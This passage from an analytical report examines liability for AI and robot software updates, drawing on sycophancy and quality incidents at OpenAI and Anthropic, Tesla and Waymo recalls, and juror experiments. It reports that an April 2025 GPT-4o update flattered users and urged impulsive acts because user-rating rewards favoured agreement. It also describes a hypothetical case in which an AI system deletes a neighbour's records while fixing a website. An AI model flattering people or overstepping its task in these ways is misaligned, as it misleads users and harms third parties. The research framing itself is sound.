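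The visitor is the clearest exception because they can't negotiate with either firm. If neither firm is liable to the visitor, neither gains by paying the other to prevent the injury. The vendor and the hospital can bargain over who bears the visitor's loss only after the law makes one of them liable for it.

### Vendors that cannot pay

Liability has little effect on a firm that would go bankrupt before paying. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a faulty model will cause a €100,000 accident at each of 200 hospitals, for a total of €20 million. A €200,000 testing programme would cut that chance to 2 per cent, preventing €600,000 of expected harm. But a vendor with €5 million of assets and no insurance can't lose more than €5 million, so testing would reduce its expected loss by only €150,000. Since this is less than the programme costs, the vendor won't test.

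The hospitals would have a reason to intervene if they had to pay whatever the vendor couldn't, as they might under the AI LEAD Act. Each would face a €75,000 bill after an accident. Reducing the chance of an accident by three percentage points would save each hospital an average of €2,250, more than twice its €1,000 share of the programme. They could demand proof of testing. A hardware maker that is jointly liable under the EU Directive has a similar reason to check its software supplier.

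Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged less for tested models. An insurer that can't tell which vendors test must charge them all the same premium, and a vendor with full cover then has even less reason to test. Direct rules on testing avoid this problem because a regulator can stop a release before it causes any loss.

### Products that never reach the market

Stricter liability may also discourage companies from developing useful machines. In *Smart Products*, Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020) model a company that can develop a self-driving car and sell it alongside ordinary cars. The company decides each year how much to invest in safety, and launches the car once it is safe enough to attract buyers. The law makes the company pay a fixed percentage of the damage from accidents.

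When the model uses figures for the US car market, the company never develops the car if it must pay more than 29 per cent of the damage. Below that level, more liability makes the car safer in the long run but slows its early development, because the company expects to sell fewer cars at first and so has less reason to invest in them. For about the first eight years, the company's safety technology is most advanced if it has no liability. Making it pay 29 per cent of the damage produces the safest cars only after about 20 years.

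Dawid and Muehlheusser took most of their figures from data, including an accident rate of 7.4 per 100 cars a year, but chose the cost of safety investment so that a liability threshold would exist. The 29 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how much liability real carmakers would tolerate. If safety improvements were cheap enough, the company would develop the car even if it paid for all the damage, and if they were very expensive, it would never develop the car.

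Under this form of strict liability, the best policy in the model is to add no liability beyond what carmakers already face. A negligence rule does better, because the company can avoid liability by meeting a safety standard, which encourages early investment without making cars less safe later. A minimum safety standard before launch has much the same effect. Both depend on choosing the right standard, which is hard before anyone has much experience with the technology.

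Even without liability, the company invests in safety because buyers will pay more for a car that is less likely to cost them money. The law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell point to this market pressure and to safety regulation to question product liability more generally. Hylton (2013) cites their view that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products, along with a reply by John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, "The Easy Case for Products Liability Law". Market pressure is least convincing as a substitute for liability when the victim is a bystander, because a visitor hit by a hospital's robot is neither a customer nor a supplier of the hospital.

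In Dawid and Muehlheusser's basic model, there are also no updates, so each car stays as safe as it was on the day of sale. Updates would make an early launch less risky, because the company could improve cars already on the road. They could also make it more expensive, because one bad release could cause accidents across the whole fleet. A company that can send updates might therefore tolerate more liability or less, depending on how often updates cause harm and how quickly vendors correct them.

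## What the record of pushed updates shows

Nobody keeps a complete list of updates to AI systems or of the harm those updates cause. The evidence comes from mistakes that vendors chose to explain, complaints and recalls that regulators count, and a few tests in which researchers asked an old and a new version of a model the same questions.

### GPT-4o and the flattering update

OpenAI rolled out a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

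OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked useful alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training pushes a model to increase. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

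The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests of maths, coding and general behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and there was no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it, mainly because a small number of users had tried it and liked it.

That trial was a kind of staged rollout, and it failed because it measured whether people liked the model. A hospital could make the same mistake by trying a new navigation model on one robot and measuring only delivery times. A robot that was faster but less careful would then look like an improvement.

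By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system instructions late that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for up to five days. OpenAI later promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and promised fuller release notes, because it had not announced this update in advance.

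This account comes entirely from OpenAI, which did not estimate how many people the update harmed. Being this open could also cost the company money, because a claimant could use the account to argue that OpenAI released the model despite its testers' doubts.

### Faults that customers noticed first

Anthropic had a problem that unfolded more slowly that summer. According to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), one bug worsened a small percentage of answers from Claude Sonnet 4 between 5 August and 4 September. Another affected some requests to three models, including Sonnet 4, from 26 August to 5 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a third bug and reports that 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were affected in the worst hour.

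The faults were in the systems that run the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters, and the software sometimes picked worse wording than it should have. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice. Willison (2025) quotes the company's denial that it deliberately lowers quality when demand is high.

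The incident log lists the Claude API, which businesses use to build their own products, among the affected services. Even a business that had pinned a dated version of Sonnet 4 could have received worse answers, because pinning keeps the model the same but not the servers and software around it.

In spring 2026 customers complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

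- **Less reasoning.** On 4 March Anthropic reduced how long the model reasons by default, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It told users about the change and let them reverse it, but most kept the new default.
- **Lost reasoning.** On 26 March it tried to speed up conversations that had been idle for more than an hour by deleting the model's old reasoning once. A bug deleted it again at every turn, so Claude kept working while forgetting why it had made its earlier choices.
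- **Shorter answers.** On 16 April it added an instruction that limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests later included one on which performance fell by 3 per cent.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and internal use by Anthropic's staff. An unrelated experiment and a display change also hid it from the engineers, who took more than a week to find the cause. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

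| Change | In effect | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24–29 April 2025 | 5 |
| Longest-running Sonnet 4 bug | 5 August–4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | 4 March–7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 26 March–10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code, shorter answers | 16–20 April 2026 | 4 |

The day counts measure how long each change lasted, not how much damage it did. Five cases are too few for a reliable average. Still, it makes sense that OpenAI acted quickly on a personality change that millions of people could see, while an intermittent fault lasted a month. A robot that misjudges one kind of corner in a few hospitals would be more like the intermittent fault.

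Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's instructions and to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits as compensation, without requiring them to prove a breach of contract. That reset would hardly compensate a firm whose product had failed because of the bug.

### Measuring how a model has changed

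Deployers can also test for changes themselves. In an early attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the paper's two maths tests, one asking whether a number was prime and the other how many "happy" numbers lie in a range. A number is happy if repeatedly adding the squares of its digits leads to 1, as with 13, which gives 10 and then 1.

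| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or not | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting happy numbers | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |

Most of GPT-4's decline on primes came from a change in how it followed instructions. The researchers asked it to think step by step. In March it did so, but in June it usually answered only yes or no, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that request, its accuracy fell only from 59.6 per cent in March to 51.0 per cent in June.

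The first version of the paper was easier to misread because its 500 test numbers were all prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers that were not prime. They found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime", so a change in the model's usual guess had looked like a loss of ability. They also objected to the coding test, in which GPT-4 lost marks for adding text around its code, even when the code was correct.

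Chen and his co-authors then added 500 non-primes, which produced the figures in the table. A model that always gave the same answer would now score 50 per cent, and the March version scored higher. But the new non-primes were easier to identify than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor had used. More than half of the non-primes in the range are even, while Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors.

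Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. *ChatLog* (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to 21 sets of test questions at daily and monthly intervals, so it shows gradual changes that a comparison of two versions would miss. Chen and colleagues report that most of the shifts it found were below 5 per cent.

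A change that is small on average across tasks can be large on the one task a deployer relies on. The distinction between a model's habits and its abilities doesn't help the deployer much either. If the deployer's program accepts only code and the model starts adding a friendly introduction, the program may stop working even though the model writes code as well as before.

### Remote recalls reach more cars

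The record is better for vehicles because manufacturers must report safety recalls. In the United States, a manufacturer that corrects a safety defect with a software update must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, even if the vehicle never goes to a workshop.

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model it had made with Autopilot, because Autopilot might not do enough to prevent driver misuse. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that Tesla sent the fix over the network and reported its progress each quarter.

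| End of quarter | Cars Tesla counted as remedied | Share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% |
| June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% |
| December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% |
| December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

Workshop recalls fix a much smaller share of vehicles than pushed updates do. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2011 that owners had about 65 per cent of recalled passenger vehicles repaired. Tesla passed that rate before its first quarterly report.

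The comparison probably overstates the effect of sending the fix remotely. Tesla's fleet is fairly new, while older cars have often changed hands, which makes their owners harder to trace. The reports also count a car as remedied if it needed no repair or had gone back into Tesla's inventory. But owners have an obvious reason to delay a repair that requires an appointment and a morning without the car.

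Even so, 23,728 cars lacked the fix after two years. Tesla's figures don't separate cars whose owners declined the update from cars that never connected to the network. If one of these cars injured someone, whether the owner had been careless could depend on which group the car was in.

### Whether the fix worked

A recall can reach nearly every car without solving the problem. On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after identifying 20 crashes in Teslas that already had the recall update.

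NHTSA's letter to the company, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), describes a five-part fix, including larger alerts and a one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when warnings began before and after the update. Another part of the fix was meant to make it more obvious that automatic steering had switched off, but in cars already on the road, drivers had to turn this part on in a menu and could turn it off again. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2024) that he struggled to believe much analysis had shown the changes would improve safety.

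NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left two related updates out of the recall, including one meant to reduce crashes on wet roads. Leaving them out may have been reasonable if they were ordinary improvements. Tesla could also have been trying to correct a fault without admitting to a defect, which economic models suggest a manufacturer facing claims would prefer.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, has had a similar problem with cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then set off again before the lights went out. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools documented six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo finished updating its fleet on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall the next month. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school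 bus passing* (2025) reports that the company called its fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

More incidents followed in Austin in January 2026, and federal crash investigators at the NTSB are examining them. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

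The incident rate may have fallen after the update even though most of the incidents came after it, because the period after the update was longer. If there were 10 incidents in the three school months before the update and 15 in the nine school months after it, 60 per cent would have come after the update, yet the monthly rate would have halved. If the fleet had also grown, the rate per car would have fallen further. NHTSA has not published the counts, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates. Even if the rate fell, the later incidents suggest that the fix was incomplete.

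### A problem that faded

Tesla's "phantom braking" is a more encouraging example. In late 2021 owners began complaining that their cars suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour on clear roads. Complaints to the regulator, NHTSA, rose from 99 at the end of the year to 314 by mid-February 2022, and Tesla sent out two relevant updates in February and March. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA, which had identified no collisions, then closed the case without requiring anything from Tesla.

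The updates probably helped, but complaints are an uncertain measure. NHTSA noticed that the complaints coincided with news coverage and with its own announcement of an investigation, so some of the later decline may just reflect fading publicity. Tesla's own records also contained 25,731 reports, more than twenty times the 1,182 that NHTSA received, so the public complaints alone understated the problem.

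Tesla may have caused the braking when it stopped using radar alongside cameras in mid-2021. NHTSA found that some of the company's complaint data fitted that timing. If that change was the cause, Tesla's later updates were correcting a problem the company had introduced.

NHTSA also closed an inquiry into a feature for moving a parked Tesla by phone. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports about 100 low-speed crashes among nearly 2.6 million cars and no injuries.

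### Restricting a machine until the fix is ready

A vendor that operates the machines itself can also restrict where and when they run while it works on a permanent fix. In 2026 Waymo recalled cars that might drive into standing water on faster roads. It did not yet have a permanent fix, so it updated its maps and restricted driving in bad weather. NHTSA records that every affected car had these limits by 20 April. When Waymo found that its cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software, according to another NHTSA recall notice.

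Waymo could do this easily because it owns the cars, as it noted in its school bus filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The vendor of the hospital's robots can write the fix, but the hospital decides which corridors to close. To get the same protection, the vendor has to either warn the hospital clearly and quickly or keep the power to restrict the robots itself. Keeping that power also gives the vendor more of the responsibility.

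### Recalls of AI medical devices

Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues counted recalls of AI medical devices in a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*. Of the 950 devices that the US regulator, the FDA, had authorised by November 2024, 60 (about 6 per cent) were involved in 182 recalls. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

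The early recalls suggest that some devices reached hospitals with faults that more testing would have found. But many of the devices were new, and a device authorised in 2024 could not yet have had a late recall, so the true share of early recalls is probably lower. The figures also don't separate original faults from those that an update introduced. And a recall may be a software correction, so a vendor that repairs its products conscientiously can look worse than one that doesn't.

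### Deployers who wait

Most research on deployers' delays in installing updates comes from computer security. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2024 found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious vulnerabilities on a US government list of flaws that attackers were already using.

Two months can be too long to wait before installing a security fix. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw on 14 March 2017, and the WannaCry attack used that flaw 59 days later, on 12 May. The health service's own security advisers had told NHS trusts to install the fix, but the attack still disrupted about a third of trusts in England, according to the National Audit Office. Some hospitals had to cancel appointments and send ambulances elsewhere.

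These delays concern ordinary computers, and hospitals might take longer to update a robot's navigation model. Waiting also has benefits, since a company that waited a week to install the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 would have avoided the crash.

### Updates that leave no record

None of these sources gives the proportion of updates that cause harm, and updates that work well are rarely reported. OpenAI comes closest, since it mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and describes withdrawing one. That doesn't mean one update in five is harmful, because the others may have caused problems that nobody traced to them, and vendors make many smaller changes that they never announce.

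A fair test would compare machines with and without an update over the same period. NHTSA tried to do this in its Autopilot inquiry by asking Tesla for the miles driven each week on Autopilot, with and without the fix. Even that comparison could mislead, because owners who install updates promptly may also drive more carefully. A vendor can avoid this problem by choosing at random which machines get the new version first, but it usually has no duty to publish the results. Withheld fixes are even harder to find, because there may be no record of them outside the company.

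It is also unclear whether liability influenced any of these decisions. Tesla filed its Autopilot recall about eight weeks after NHTSA began meeting with the company to discuss the agency's concerns, and Waymo filed its school bus recall during a federal investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to unhappy users, many of whom could cancel a subscription. Pressure from regulators and customers is enough to explain all four decisions, but Tesla was also defending lawsuits over Autopilot crashes at the time, and its lawyers' advice is confidential.

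The new EU Directive is also unlikely to show clearly how liability law affects vendors' testing of updates. A vendor will usually send the same update to robots under the old rules and robots under the new ones, so comparing the two groups would miss even a large effect.

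## How jurors and firms have responded to liability rules

Experiments give some idea of how people respond to liability, although the record of past updates can't show whether it made vendors more careful. In some experiments, volunteers act as jurors in invented cases. Others are natural experiments, in which a new law or a wave of lawsuits affects some companies or products but not similar ones.

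### Blame that an AI system cannot bear

An AI system can't be a defendant or pay damages, but people sometimes blame it anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whom jurors blame when they have to choose someone other than the AI. They recruited 199 people in the United States and taught them a simplified test of legal fault. Each participant then judged two of four cases in which a victim lost $100,000. In one case, a restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from a server the owner and neighbour shared. In another, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot. The chatbot's company trained a new version on the novel, and that version gave long passages to strangers.

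Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI company and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check in both cases, 36 per cent gave the system some fault in at least one case. They did so most often in the novel and website cases, where the company had contributed to the harm. People who thought of their own AI tools as having a mind were barely more likely to blame the system.

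The researchers then told everyone that the system could not legally bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. If the company should answer for its system as an employer does for an employee, it should take on all of the system's share. Instead, some blame moved to the victim or the user in 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI. Scaling up all the remaining shares in proportion would also move some blame to them, and after allowing for that, the figure was 27 per cent. Both figures are percentages of answers, so they don't measure how much blame moved.

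Three participants gave the same first answer in the novel case: 10 per cent to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI system. They then redistributed the AI system's 15 per cent very differently.

| Second answer | Author | Company | Editor | Most the author can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| In proportion to the first answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
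| More to the author and editor | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The third participant even reduced the company's own share, which would cost the author $15,000 compared with the first. However, some people may change their answers just because someone asks them again, and the experiment had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI system still on the list. All the participants had degrees, and they decided from a one-paragraph description without hearing from lawyers or other jurors.

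The same company developed and ran the AI system in every case, so the experiment can't show how jurors would divide fault between a vendor and a separate business that deploys its product. Nguyen and colleagues leave that division mainly to contracts. The restaurant owner is most like the hospital, because he let the system act for him. But he had no technical skills, while a hospital can be expected to supervise its robots and perhaps test new versions.

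### Telling jurors what a verdict will cost

In many American states, one percentage point of fault can decide who pays. A victim who is 50 per cent at fault may recover nothing, and a defendant who is 51 per cent at fault may have to pay the other defendant's share too. In the last stage of the experiment, about two-thirds of the participants learned one rule with such a threshold. The others learned only rules under which payments change gradually. A calculator showed all participants the dollar amounts that would result from their percentages.

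Learning a threshold rule made answers 3.9 percentage points more likely to fall on the victim's side of the threshold (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant raised the company's share from 10 per cent to exactly 51 and justified this by assuming that the company had promised to keep the novel safe, though the description mentioned no such promise.

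Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures could make careless AI companies and users jointly and severally liable without leading jurors to invent fault. This would protect a victim when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to the victim.

The evidence for Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion is thin. The estimate for the 51 per cent rule is compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of 15 points. Participants also didn't know which defendant could pay, whereas real jurors may guess that a software company is richer than its customer. Best and Donohue's 2012 study of real cases, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50 per cent in states where this would bar compensation. Those states may differ in other ways, but the finding is a reason not to assume that jurors ignore the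 consequences.

### Cars with and without a human driver

Experiments on automated cars seem to give conflicting results about whether people blame the human or the machine more. Awad, Levine and their co-authors (2020) asked participants about crashes in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. One drove, and the other could intervene. If only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but if both did, they blamed the person more. The table shows the difference in blame on a scale of 0 to 100.

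| Version of the experiment | Participants | Extra blame for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Short written stories | 786 | 16.9 |
| Short written stories, repeated | 382 | 17.5 |
| A choice between hitting one pedestrian and five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| Newspaper articles, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Awad and Levine and their co-authors worry that juries will therefore put too little pressure on carmakers, and suggest that safety regulation may be needed. The result is consistent in direction, but the difference almost disappears, at 2.6 points, in the sample that best represents American jurors. A difference that small is weak evidence of how juries will decide cases.

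In contrast, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed machines more than humans for the same mistake. In their two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, each car had only one driver, which was a human for some participants and a machine for others. The difference in blame was small, and inconclusive for simple driving situations in the larger study. Participants did not expect the machine to drive better, so disappointed expectations don't explain the result. They may have thought a machine should meet a higher standard before anyone lets it drive.

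The results are compatible because the two groups made different comparisons. People can blame a human who shares control for failing to stop the machine, but they have nobody else in the car to blame when the machine drives alone. The first group's data fit this explanation. In the repeated study, participants gave the machine a score of 76 when it drove alone, but only 60 when it made the same mistake with a human backup driver.

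In variant A of the corridor accident, the robot drives itself and the hospital can't refuse the update, so jurors may put most of the blame on the vendor. In variant B, the hospital could have prevented the accident by installing the safety update, so jurors may blame the vendor less, even if its original model was at fault. The *Benavides* jury put two-thirds of the responsibility on the driver and one-third on Tesla, which fits this pattern. But jurors may judge a hospital more strictly than an individual driver. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals.

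The vendor's conduct before the accident may also matter. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues studied 2,647 people and found that they blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers when the description left out the details of the accident. Participants' judgements depended heavily on intention and on the effort made to prevent the harm. A vendor that can show it tested carefully might therefore receive less blame, although poor test results would presumably increase it.

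Judges may have similar biases. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* reports experiments in which judges deciding fault and damages were biased against self-driving cars. This matters for vendors sued in Europe, where judges rather than juries decide most injury claims.

### Who people think should pay

In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*, Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues (2023) asked 572 people how much the users and developers of machines should pay in 37 situations. Participants thought both should pay, but developers more. The amounts varied widely between situations, and depended partly on how morally wrong the event seemed and whether it had a victim.

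Lima (2023) found that people blamed both developers and users heavily for harm caused by algorithms, and warned that powerful companies could use explanations of their systems to shift responsibility. For example, a vendor might explain in detail to the hospital why the robot turned too tightly, then argue that the hospital understood the risk. That would be unfair if the hospital could not change how the robot turned.

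*Not in Control, but Liable?* studies a situation closer to the hospital's. It compares how people judge the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi, none of whom can control the vehicle. People held the first two more responsible for a crash than the ordinary taxi's passenger, mainly because they expected those two to foresee what might happen. A hospital that could not refuse an update might therefore still get some blame for choosing to use robots.

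None of these experiments varied who controlled an update, and there may be no published experiment that did. The novel case comes closest because the new version of the chatbot caused the leak, but the company controlled that version for every participant. A better test would describe the corridor accident to several groups and vary only whether the hospital could refuse the new model. Participants should also assign each party a percentage of fault, since agreeing that both are to blame doesn't determine what each one pays.

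### Owners who lost the right to sue

In the United States, the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most product liability claims against the makers of small aircraft once an aircraft was more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) uses this change to study moral hazard (taking less care because someone else bears the loss) by looking at how owners reacted when manufacturers no longer had to pay.

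A change in liability normally affects both the manufacturer and the owner, so it's hard to tell which of them caused a change in the number of accidents. Here, the manufacturer had designed the aircraft at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change it, so any sudden difference when an aircraft turned 18 probably came from owners and pilots.

Helland and Tabarrok measured the effect in several ways, using a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and adjusting for each aircraft's age, model and year of manufacture.

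| Comparison | Change in the yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Older and younger aircraft, before and after the Act | −11.2% |
| Aircraft that turned 18 after the Act | −11.6% |
| Only aircraft aged 17 and 19 | About −15%, not statistically significant |
| An imaginary law in 1987 | No significant change |

The first result means that about 6.6 aircraft in every 1,000 had an accident each year, instead of 7.4. The last row checks whether aircraft became safer at age 18 for some other reason. If they did, the imaginary law would probably have seemed to work too. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) gives a slightly larger estimate of 13.6 per cent, from the final 2012 version of the study.

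Owners seem to have become more careful. They kept about 5 per cent fewer aircraft in use and flew much less at night. Among aircraft in accidents caused only by weather, more had been inspected within the past year, and more pilots had filed flight plans and worn seat belts. The researchers used these accidents because the pilot's precautions should have had little effect on whether they happened, so the aircraft involved are closer to a random sample.

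Part of the improvement came from people flying less, which is a loss if the flights were useful. The number of lives saved is also uncertain. Helland and Tabarrok estimated that an 11 per cent reduction would mean about 58 fewer deaths a year, but when they separated minor accidents from serious ones, only the minor ones appeared to fall. They considered that result too extreme to rely on, because it implied that minor accidents had almost disappeared. Still, if most of the improvement was in minor accidents, the Act probably saved far fewer than 58 lives a year.

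The study supports the two-party accident model's prediction that an operator takes more care when the other party doesn't pay. But pilots risk their own lives and aircraft, while a hospital's robots can injure visitors. If the law barred visitors from suing the vendor, the hospital would have a financial reason to supervise its robots more closely only if it was liable to the visitors.

The vendor can also keep changing the robot, which the maker of an old aircraft could not do. A similar exemption for robots would give the hospital more reason to be careful but the vendor less reason to test updates. Helland and Tabarrok's model does not predict which effect would be larger, so their 11 per cent estimate is most relevant to a robot that no longer receives updates.

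The 1994 Act also starts a new 18-year period for each new component. If courts treated a navigation model as a component, the vendor of a 19-year-old robot could still be sued over a model installed last month, though not over the original wheels. In contrast, an ordinary update does not restart the EU's ten-year limit.

### When liability keeps old machines in use

Liability can also affect safety by changing how often people replace their machines. Nelson and Drews studied American small aircraft in the years before the Act in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (2008). Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986. According to Nelson and Drews, this reduced sales of new aircraft by 90 per cent, so people kept flying older ones. They estimate that the older fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led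 more people to build aircraft at home, and home-built aircraft had more accidents.

It is hard to know how much of the fall in sales came from liability. Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022) examines whether lawsuits caused the industry's collapse. The early 1980s also brought a deep recession and high interest rates, which make expensive aircraft harder to buy. But Cessna and Beech, which had stopped making small aircraft because of liability, started again soon after Congress limited it. Pilots' associations had lobbied for the Act even though their members would lose the right to sue, which suggests that many pilots thought liability did them more harm than good.

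Updates could reduce this problem. An old aircraft usually needs new equipment to become safer, while a robot may only need a new AI model, so a hospital may be able to fix an old robot's faults without replacing it. But if liability makes vendors stop supporting old robots, and high prices stop hospitals from replacing them, the result could resemble the ageing aircraft fleet.

### Suppliers that left the implant market

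Liability can discourage innovation even at companies that nobody has sued. In the 1980s, the American company Vitek made jaw implants with a coating that contained Teflon, a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. Many implants broke apart inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had earned only a few cents from the material in each implant. DuPont won most of the cases, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling polymers for permanent implants.

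In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this increase in suppliers' risk. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. Patents for polymers did not fall significantly, presumably because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. The suppliers could leave the implant market with little loss, while implant makers struggled to replace the materials.

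The comparison assumes that patents for implants and other devices would otherwise have followed similar trends, which may not be quite right because the same scandals could have made patients and doctors wary of implants. Patents also measure inventions rather than benefits to patients, and some of the implants that nobody developed might have been dangerous. Still, the suppliers' withdrawal is a convincing explanation for much of the decline.

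A small robot vendor may depend on a large AI company in the same way. Suppose the AI company earns $50,000 a year supplying the vendor with a language model, and expects $80,000 a year in legal costs and damages. It could raise its price, pay for better tests or bar customers from using the model in robots. If robots are a tiny part of its business, barring that use may be the easiest choice.

A supplier's withdrawal could have faster and broader effects on robots than it did on implants. When DuPont stopped selling Teflon to implant makers, the implants already in patients did not stop working. If an AI company withdraws a cloud model, every robot that depends on it could stop the same day. If the model runs on the robots, they may keep working but no longer receive fixes.

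In 1998, Congress protected most suppliers of raw materials for medical implants from lawsuits over the implants. That made sense for a company that sold a general-purpose material and had no role in designing the implant. The argument is weaker for an AI company that keeps updating the model in robots already in use, because an update may cause an accident and the company can test it before release. An exemption could instead cover suppliers that provide a fixed version of a model and let the robot vendor decide when to change it. This would also give AI companies a reason to offer such version pinning.

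### Lawsuits and new products

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study by Galasso and Luo, combined records of patients' lawsuits with records of new products from leading medical device companies. After lawsuits over one type of device, the companies being sued became less likely to introduce new products, as did other companies that made the same type of device. The decline did not spread to other types, and the companies did not apply for fewer patents.

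These results suggest that the companies continued their research but launched fewer products, or launched them later. However, patients are more likely to sue over devices that already have problems, and a company might delay its next device to fix those problems even if nobody sued. Fewer launches also do not always harm patients, since the delayed products may be safer.

The findings may apply to robot vendors. If one vendor's update injures visitors and the accident is widely reported, its competitors could delay their own new models too. The delay would be useful if they spent it testing how their robots turn corners, but harmful if the delayed release also contained a security fix. Galasso and Luo counted new products, so their results don't show whether companies also delay corrections to products already in use.
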